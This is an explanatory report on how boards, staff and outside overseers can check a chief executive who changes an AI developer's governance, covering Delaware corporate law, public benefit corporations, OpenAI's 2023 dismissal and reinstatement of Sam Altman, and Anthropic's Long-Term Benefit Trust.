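# How boards, staff and outside overseers can check a leader who changes an AI developer's governance

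## How AI developers are governed and how a leader can change the rules

Corporate governance is the set of rules and positions that determine who controls a company, who oversees the people running it, and what those people may do. In most industries it concerns managers and investors, but at the companies that build the most capable AI models it concerns everyone else too, because much of the restraint on those companies comes from their own internal rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each given power to a mission guardian, a person or body whose task is to protect the company's purpose rather than its investors.

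A chief executive can try to weaken an overseer they find inconvenient. In this report, a governance change is a change to who controls an AI developer, who oversees its leaders, or which safety rules bind them. A check is a power or pressure that can delay, alter, block or reverse such a change. Some governance changes require a stockholder vote and a public filing, while others can be made by email.

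### Who holds power in a company

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their basic governance structure. Stockholders elect the board of directors. The board manages the company or directs those who do, under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter. The bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve, so in practice the board hires the chief executive and can dismiss him, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023.

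Stockholders normally vote on directors once a year, and each share carries one vote unless the company's certificate provides otherwise, according to the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director at any time without giving a reason, but they usually need cause if directors serve staggered terms. Directors cannot remove one another. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, repeated this well-established rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010) and struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*.

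A company's certificate of incorporation and bylaws set the rules for how it is governed. The certificate is the founding legal document and sets the company's purpose, share classes and voting rights. The bylaws cover working matters such as the number of directors, and they may not contradict the certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, stockholders can change the bylaws, and the certificate may give the board the same power. The certificate is harder to change because the board must propose any amendment and a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it, according to the law textbook Open Casebook.

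The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* has looser rules for nonprofits without stock. Such a nonprofit's board can amend its certificate alone unless the certificate gives members a say. These rules matter for OpenAI because it has a nonprofit at the top of its structure.

Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company, charity or purpose they serve. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means putting the company's interest ahead of their own. A certificate may excuse directors from paying damages for a careless decision, but not for a disloyal one or for acts in bad faith. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. This is fair to a director whom the chief executive has misled, but it also gives a passive director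 little legal reason to investigate.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, states that the company's public benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

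The balancing duty lets directors delay a profitable product or turn down a higher-paying buyer for the sake of the mission, but it does not compel them to do either. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets the duty if the decision is informed, free of personal interest, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so a member of the public cannot sue them for betraying the developer's purpose.

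Stockholders in a public benefit corporation (PBC) can sue to enforce its directors' duty to consider the public benefit, but only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI at $135 billion in October 2025. That implies a company worth $500 billion, in which stockholders would need about $10 billion in shares to meet the 2% threshold. For Anthropic's investors, the lower threshold applies once the company's shares are listed on a national exchange. Every PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report, and its board chooses the standards.

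The Court of Chancery applied these rules to a sale of control for the first time on July 29, 2026. *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. The company had run short of cash, and two lenders who already held about a quarter of its common stock offered a deal that could convert their debt into shares and leave them with 85% of the company. A committee of independent directors approved it without a stockholder vote. Some stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

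The plaintiffs lost, and Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The court held that the duty to seek the best price when selling control of an ordinary company does not fit a PBC. To show that the directors were uninformed, the plaintiffs needed to plead facts about all three interests that PBC directors must balance, but they pleaded facts only about money. To show that no sensible person would have approved the deal, they would have had to prove corporate waste, meaning terms so one-sided that no reasonable person would accept them. The court left open whether judges should scrutinize such sales more closely in future. It also suggested that this committee would have passed a stricter test, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision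 Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

The case suggests that PBC status alone is unlikely to stop a determined leader. Control of a mission-driven company could pass to its creditors, the stockholders had no vote, and the directors' protection held when first tested. The PBC form does, however, protect directors who already want to put safety first.

### Who controls the leading developers

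The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, although it holds only 26% of the company's shares. Under the October 2025 restructuring agreements with two state attorneys general, a Foundation committee can halt a model's release, but Transformer noted at the time that the Foundation and the company had almost the same board members.

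Anthropic splits control between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders' Founder LLC casts 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported from the prospectus. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

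Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, so its leaders answer to Google's management and, above that, to the board of the parent company, Alphabet. Google gave its founders shares with ten votes each, while shares sold to the public carry one vote or none, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*. A founder who holds a tenth of a company's shares, with ten votes each, can outvote all the other shareholders combined if their shares carry one vote each.

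Meta, which develops its own models, also issued founder shares with ten votes each when it was still called Facebook. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that activist shareholders raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and that Meta pushed back until August 2026, when it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns.

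xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs. SpaceX's recent stock-market listing concentrated power with Musk, The Straits Times reported. Anyone who wants to check him at xAI therefore has to go through a company he dominates.

### Seven routes to a governance change

A leader who wants different directors can ask the stockholders to remove the current ones. *Avoiding Tripwires*, by the law firm Thompson Hine, warns that the stockholders' vote must be fully informed. Unless the certificate of incorporation forbids it, holders of enough votes can act by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. A leader can sometimes add directors instead. If the certificate lets the board amend the bylaws and does not fix the number of seats, a friendly majority of directors can usually create new seats and fill them without a stockholder vote.

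Mergers are a second way to rewrite a certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, a merger agreement can replace the surviving company's certificate entirely. An ordinary amendment that harms one class of shares needs that class's separate consent, but the merger section requires only a majority of the outstanding voting stock. A guardian that holds a special share should therefore have its veto over mergers written into the certificate.

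Issuing new shares can also shift control. The board issues stock, and under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, it can attach extra votes to new shares by its own resolution if the certificate has already authorised it to set the terms. The table shows the consent each route usually needs, though a company's documents can require more.

| Route | What the leader does | Whose consent the law or the company's documents normally require |
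|---|---|---|
| Replacing directors | Has overseers voted out, or presses them to resign, and fills the seats | Removal: holders of a majority of the votes, or of the class that elected the director (Delaware Code, § 141). Filling a vacancy: usually the remaining directors (Delaware Code, § 223) |
| Amending the certificate | Rewrites the purpose, share classes or voting rights | The board, then a majority of the outstanding voting stock, plus any class whose rights suffer (Delaware Code, § 242) |
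| Restructuring or merging | Moves the business into a company with different rules | For a merger, the board and a majority of the outstanding voting stock, with exceptions for small share issues and some holding-company reorganisations (Delaware Code, § 251). Attorneys general also have a say where a charity is involved |
| Issuing shares with extra votes | Dilutes the votes of those who might object | The board alone if the certificate already authorises it; otherwise a certificate amendment (Delaware Code, §§ 151–152) |
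| Rewriting the safety framework | Loosens the tests or safeguards the company has promised | Whoever the framework names, usually executives or the board; no stockholder vote |
| Dissolving or starving a safety team | Closes the team, or cuts its staff and computing power | Management's ordinary authority; no vote |
| Withholding information | Leaves overseers unaware that there is anything to decide | Nobody's. Directors can demand records, if they know to ask (Delaware Code, § 220) |

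A leader can usually rewrite the safety framework, cut a safety team or withhold information without a vote. The statute reserves only a few decisions for stockholders, chiefly electing directors, amending the certificate and approving mergers. The board has authority over everything else and usually delegates most of it to executives. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards required at each level of capability. It is not part of the certificate or bylaws, so the procedures for amending those documents do not protect it.

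A developer could close this gap through its certificate, which may regulate the board's powers and require a larger vote for any corporate action. The company could therefore require its guardian's consent to weaken the safety framework. If the certificate requires a supermajority for an action, removing that requirement takes the same supermajority. Anthropic's 2023 terms went part of the way. Morley and colleagues describe a right for the trustees to receive advance notice of certain key board actions, but this right does not let the trustees block them.

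Withholding information can keep the other protections from working. Any director may inspect the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, it must prove that the director's purpose is improper, and the Court of Chancery can order access quickly. But a director who hasn't heard that a safety test was skipped has no reason to request the records.

### Why leaders need discretion

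Companies usually change their governance for ordinary reasons, not to weaken oversight. They replace directors who retire, and they merge teams when the work changes. A safety framework written for last year's models may test for the wrong things. If every edit to it required a stockholder vote, the company would have to give at least ten days' notice of a meeting each time, even when the edit made the framework stricter. Changes can also be urgent for financial reasons. MPower's board faced a cash shortage, and a company that runs out of cash cannot protect its mission.

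Overseers can also be wrong. They are often part-time and know less about the technology than the people they oversee. They may mistake an ordinary quarrel for a danger, or stop a release that would have done more good than harm. An overseer without a financial stake is harder to influence with money, but also loses no money when a bad decision ruins the company. Anthropic's lawyers took that risk seriously. The 2023 terms let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call a kind of failsafe. The same provision could also let investors weaken a trust that was working as intended. No design removes this problem, because anyone with enough power to stop a reckless leader could also use it against a sensible one.

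### Five conditions for a working check

The test below therefore assesses whether a check can work, not whether the people using it have good judgment. A check usually needs all five conditions, and strength in four may not make up for weakness in the fifth. Tarnbrook is an invented AI developer.

- Information: the overseer learns of the change, and the facts behind it, early enough to matter. If Tarnbrook's chief executive cuts safety testing from eight weeks to one and leaves it out of the board papers, the board has nothing to vote on.
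- Legal authority: the overseer has a power that a court would enforce. Tarnbrook's safety advisers may oppose a launch unanimously, but if the bylaws only oblige the company to consult them, the launch goes ahead.
- Independence: the overseer can refuse the leader without losing a job, a seat or a fortune. A Tarnbrook director whose savings are all in company stock will find it hard to vote for a delay that halves the share price.
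- Leverage: the leader loses something valuable by ignoring the overseer. Tarnbrook's chief executive can shrug off a critical letter from three researchers, but not from the three hundred whose departure would end the next training run.
- Time to act: the overseer can use its power before the change becomes too costly to undo. Tarnbrook's trustees may have every right to replace the board, but if they need thirty days to do so and the merger closes in ten, they will be replacing the board of a company that no longer exists.

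## Dismissing the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

Dismissal is the most direct check a board has on a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who voted him out had lost their seats. The directors gave way after almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, with jobs at Microsoft available to them. No court had overruled the directors, and a later review accepted that they had the authority to dismiss him.

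### Six directors and four votes

The six-member board governed OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that then controlled the business behind ChatGPT. Three members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it noted that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

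A majority of this board could remove any other director, which the directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do. The bylaws let them act by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. Three directors had resigned and OpenAI had not filled their seats, so four votes were enough. The three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote, and Altman could stop them by winning over any one of the four.

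Microsoft had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023), but it had no seat on the board. Employees had no vote either, so OpenAI's formal rules allowed the directors to ignore both Microsoft and the staff.

### The evidence behind the vote

Sutskever took the first step, according to Toner's 2026 testimony in a lawsuit brought against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. She said that Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, and that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single incident (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever told the same court that he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, "for a long time" (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

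The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces his sworn deposition of October 1, 2025, in which he said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He said he sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". Zvi's *OpenAI #16* gives a figure of seventy pages, taken from an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026. That count may include a second memo, which Sutskever wrote about Brockman.

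Sutskever based much of the memo on secondhand information. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He told the lawyers that he now saw secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

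Murati had firsthand knowledge of at least one such exchange. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Signed notes of interviews with her and Kwon would have been much harder to dismiss than screenshots that had passed through a third person.

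The directors had their own complaints. In a May 2024 podcast, excerpted in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. The board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest. The blog post *OpenAI* describes both as cases of withholding information rather than lying, and asks for clarification.

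Helen Toner said that OpenAI's board was not told in advance about ChatGPT's release. It is hard to judge how much this mattered. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts her claim but treats the omission as serious only if Altman broke a specific rule or expectation of the board, and nobody has made such a rule public. Toner testified that the omission did not surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

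Other allegations are more damaging. Toner said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. According to a press report, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman misrepresented her position on removing Toner to another director. The quarrel over Toner's seat began with a paper she published in October 2023, which praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot. The Decoder reported that Altman then allegedly met directors one by one to get her removed, playing their statements off against each other. Sutskever thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and testified that he too had supported her removal at one point. Since Altman was not alone in wanting Toner gone, the dispute is about what he told each director about the others' views.

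Altman denies that he was dishonest. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and he said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" (California Insider, *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that he mostly responded to the former directors' accusations by asking for the specific testimony or saying he was not aware of them.

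The witnesses against Altman have interests too, since Murati and Sutskever have both founded their own AI companies. Sutskever also got his screenshots from Murati, so their accounts corroborate each other less than two independent accounts would. A jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, but his case concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman was candid. Both sides agree that trust had broken down, but they disagree about whether Altman meant to deceive anyone.

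### From dismissal to return

The directors told Altman he was dismissed on a video call around noon in California on Friday, minutes before they told the public. Their statement gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive at once. The directors removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay and report to Murati. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

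The board had given Microsoft little notice and Altman none. The directors wanted to act before he could organize opposition, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal*. That advantage lasted about a day. Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to The New Yorker, and his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. In one call, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him replying that he could not change his personality. Zvi notes that Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it.

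The Verge reported that by Saturday the directors had agreed in principle to resign and take Altman back, but a deadline passed without a deal. The executives were pressing them hard, and in one meeting said that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would go against its mission. Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with the mission, according to Sutskever's deposition. A nonprofit director can defend that view because her duty is to the mission. But Toner was speaking to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company's survival, and Sutskever thought she was wrong in the circumstances.

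Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati and other executives wanted a new board, but the directors looked for a different chief executive. Two candidates reportedly turned them down, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, refused to discuss a deal that could have merged the two companies. The directors settled on Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team.

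On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or about 97%, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Microsoft was ready to hire them all, as Altman later confirmed in a message to staff that OpenAI published. Employees also had reason to want the crisis over because the dismissal put at risk a share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

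Sutskever also signed the letter. He testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive under a three-member board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took another seat. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and Thrive's purchase went ahead. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

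In return, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an internal investigation. People still dispute who set the terms. According to California Insider, Altman testified that he came back at the board's invitation, while Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions, which included removing the original board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval.

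### What the 2024 review found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. Altman rejoined the board the same day, and three new directors were added.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted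 in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Toner also emphasised trust in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*. She said the directors were not getting the information they needed to do their job, and could not do it without trusting the chief executive. But some of the information they doubted was about safety, so the explanations based on trust and safety overlap. Gary Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor and Summers, in their public reply to Toner, treated safety as the issue and ignored the breakdown in trust that their own review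 had found.

One weakness of the review is that WilmerHale reported to a committee whose members had gained their seats in the deal that brought Altman back. Another is that, without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. The summary confirms that the directors had lost trust in Altman but does not answer the central question of whether he had misled them.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

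Four directors remained on the board after Friday, and when Sutskever changed his mind, the other three could still have outvoted him. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had the legal power to remove them. There are several explanations for why pressure from outside the board still succeeded.

The directors may have explained too little. Employees had to weigh one vague phrase against a leader they knew. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen, took the job intending to investigate why it had dismissed Altman. A fuller statement could have saved the dismissal only by changing the minds of people with a lot to lose. The complaint about ChatGPT's launch probably would not have done that, since the launch had made the company famous and its shares valuable. Murati's account of the safety review had a better chance, because staff could have checked it with the lawyers. But the directors needed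 her permission to use it, and by Sunday she was trying to bring Altman back.

The board appears to have lacked a prepared successor. OpenAI predicted a "seamless transition" to Murati when it announced the dismissal, but two days later the board was replacing her. She testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors may have taken her complaints as support for dismissal, but people often complain about a boss they want to keep. The board needed a successor who had agreed beforehand to stay, defend the decision and persuade the other executives to remain.

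Money mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. If the share sale had already closed, or Thrive had promised to buy under any chief executive, employees would have had one less reason to sign, but they would still have owned shares in a company whose leaders were leaving. Some may also have signed out of loyalty or fear. Toner has claimed that many employees worried about retaliation if they did not support Altman. Sutskever's case counts against a purely financial explanation, because he signed and has testified that he was not worried about losing his equity.

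Microsoft's offer made the threat in the letter far more credible, because quitting is much less risky for 745 people who can move together to a well-funded laboratory than for one employee who leaves alone. The dismissal could have survived this threat only if Microsoft had stayed neutral or OpenAI had had other sources of money and computing power. However, the offer and the letter only partly explain the outcome. If The Verge was right, executives and investors had nearly reversed the dismissal by Saturday, when the directors agreed in principle to resign. That was a day before Microsoft's announcement and two days before the letter.

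Finally, the decision may simply have been wrong. WilmerHale's finding allows for this but does not establish it, because conduct can justify dismissal without requiring it. If the decision was wrong, the directors needed worse conduct or firmer evidence to justify dismissing Altman. They could first have reprimanded him and set written reporting rules, but such rules depend on the honesty of the person reporting, which the directors doubted. And employees can force out a board even when its reasons are sound. The law professor Jesse Fried, judging the directors by the result, told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that they "achieved the exact opposite of their mission".

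The best-supported explanation for why the dismissal failed is that the directors had not secured the people they needed before they acted. They probably needed at least two commitments in advance, from senior executives to stay and from Microsoft to wait. Explaining the dismissal better would have helped to win both, but probably would not have been enough once the resignations began. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public good without regulation.

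### What directors can do before they act

Directors should put their expectations in writing long before any dispute. If OpenAI's board had required advance notice of major launches and disclosure of financial interests, the conduct Toner complained about, involving ChatGPT and the Startup Fund, would have broken written rules. Directors who suspect a problem should interview witnesses themselves and keep dated notes. They should also raise at least some of the incidents with the chief executive before they vote, since WilmerHale faulted the old board for giving Altman no chance to respond.

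Directors also need their own lawyers. A company's lawyers work with its executives every day and may resist a board that turns against those executives. Toner accused an OpenAI lawyer of trying to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic during the crisis, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). An independent lawyer can tell a director whether such a threat has any legal basis, and can warn the board when its evidence is weak.

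Directors who meet senior staff several times a year, without the chief executive present, can check a complaint against other accounts and get a sense of how many people would leave if he were dismissed. Sutskever testified that he did not interact often with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before the talks about Altman, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met.

The hardest part of preparing a dismissal is sounding out executives and investors, because any of them may warn the chief executive. The four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman needed every vote, so a single leak could have given him time to change one director's mind. They could still have told Microsoft a few hours early and asked it to make no job offers for a week. Planning for a successor is easier, because every board needs such a plan in case its chief executive falls ill. A board should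 also finish a detailed statement of reasons before the vote, with a longer version for employees.

| Tactic | Cost in secrecy | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and interview notes | Rules reveal nothing. Notes can leak, and opponents can demand them in a lawsuit, as Musk's lawyers did with Sutskever's memo | Weeks of interviews |
| Independent lawyers | Low if the board hires them in quiet times; a sudden hire may alert management | A few days to brief them |
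| Direct access to staff | Low if the meetings are routine; high if they begin during a dispute | None in a crisis, but months to build trust |
| Soundings with key staff and investors | The highest of all: one person can end the surprise | Hours or days for each conversation |
| A ready successor | A general emergency plan reveals nothing; asking for a firm commitment reveals the decision | Days, or weeks for an outsider |
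| A public statement of reasons | May expose witnesses and invite a defamation claim | Days of drafting and legal review |

Directors can therefore do most of this work with little risk if they start before they distrust anyone. The steps that might reveal the plan can wait until the last day or two before the vote. Suppose the directors of Tarnbrook, the invented developer, already have their own lawyers, a file of interviews and a named emergency successor. They ask the successor for a firm commitment on Thursday evening, call the largest investor on Friday morning and vote at noon. If the successor refuses, the directors can still postpone the vote, but they then have to hope the successor keeps quiet.

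## Who elects the directors: Anthropic's trust and founder voting control

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of the company's directors and can remove the ones it elects. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman had no such body above them to back their decision or replace them with people who would stick to it. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled most other stockholder votes. How well the trust can check a chief executive depends mainly on whether it keeps its board seats filled and on who can abolish it.

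### What the trust is

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers. When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round, it amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock, which pays nothing and is held only by the trust. The stock lets the trust elect and remove certain directors but gives it no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms.

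The trust is a purpose trust, so the trustees must use their powers for a stated purpose, which is the same as Anthropic's own, and not for named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who abuse their position. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so somebody else needs that right. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. This guards against trustees who break the rules, but it gives the company they oversee and its investors the power to sue them.

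The trust has five seats, each with a one-year term. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their own successors, so a chief executive cannot simply appoint a friendly trustee. But a trustee who falls out with the others can lose the seat within a year, and the group's expertise can drift as its members choose people like themselves.

Only one of the trust's first five members from 2023 remains, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic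 filed to go public.

The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend. None of the four current trustees comes from AI safety research, although Anthropic still lists it among the fields the trustees should cover. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with a governance background may be good at choosing directors and noticing conflicts of interest, but they are probably less able to tell when a technical report leaves out an important test.

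### The delayed majority

At first the trust could elect only a small part of the board. Anthropic let the trust's share grow in steps tied to dates and to the money the company raised, and promised it a majority within four years. The company did this gradually because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design and thought that a young company works best with few people to consult.

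An earlier version of the certificate set the last step at May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The trust therefore depended on the board to decide when the company had met the funding milestone.

Trust-appointed directors became a majority on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, cited this appointment when he asked whether Anthropic had kept its promise, and answered "Kinda." The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had appointed earlier, left the board in May. The trust did not replace him quickly.

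*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the seven-seat board as it stood in early October. The trust had the right to elect four directors, a majority. It had elected Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell, and its fourth seat was vacant. The common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors holding preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. Because of the vacancy, the trust had elected only three of the six sitting directors.

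### What the trustees know and what they can do with it

The trust must receive advance notice of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of a majority of the company's shares. An earlier certificate gave the trust five calendar days' notice of a sale of stock carrying half or more of the votes. In that time the trustees would have to meet, decide what to do, replace any directors who disagreed with them and get the new board to act. They might manage this if they already had replacement directors in mind.

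The trustees also receive information about safety. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the company consulted them before changing the framework and sent them its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model. This information comes from the company, so a leader could hide a problem from the trustees by leaving it out of the reports. The directors the trust elects are better placed because they can inspect company records themselves if they suspect a problem.

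*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees lose confidence in him, they first have to persuade the directors they elected to dismiss him. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them with others who can vote to do so. The other three directors cannot block the dismissal if all four trust-elected seats are filled and those four directors agree.

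The founders could not reverse such a dismissal through an ordinary stockholder vote, because their votes elect only a minority of the board and the board chooses the officers. They could still threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023. Trustees planning a dismissal would need to find out which founders would stay, without alerting the chief executive.

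### A board split three to three

The vacancy that Kreps left could affect the outcome of a close vote. Suppose that in early October 2026 management asked the board to loosen a safety test, and the two Amodeis and Razavi voted in favour while the trust's three directors voted against. The tied motion would normally fail, leaving the old test in force.

Under the certificate that applied before the listing, however, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With one trust seat empty, Amodei could therefore have used his second vote to pass the change. He could also have defeated a stricter test proposed by the trust's directors if the board had split the same way.

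In a vote on dismissing Amodei himself, his conflict of interest would probably have ruled out the tie-break. But three votes out of six would still not have been a majority, so he would have kept his job unless one of the other directors changed sides.

The trust could have solved this problem by electing a fourth director, which would have given its side a four-to-three majority. It had known about the vacancy since May. As loops noted, the trust appeared to be a party to a voting agreement that might limit whom it could appoint. Unless that agreement prevented an appointment, the trust was responsible for the delay.

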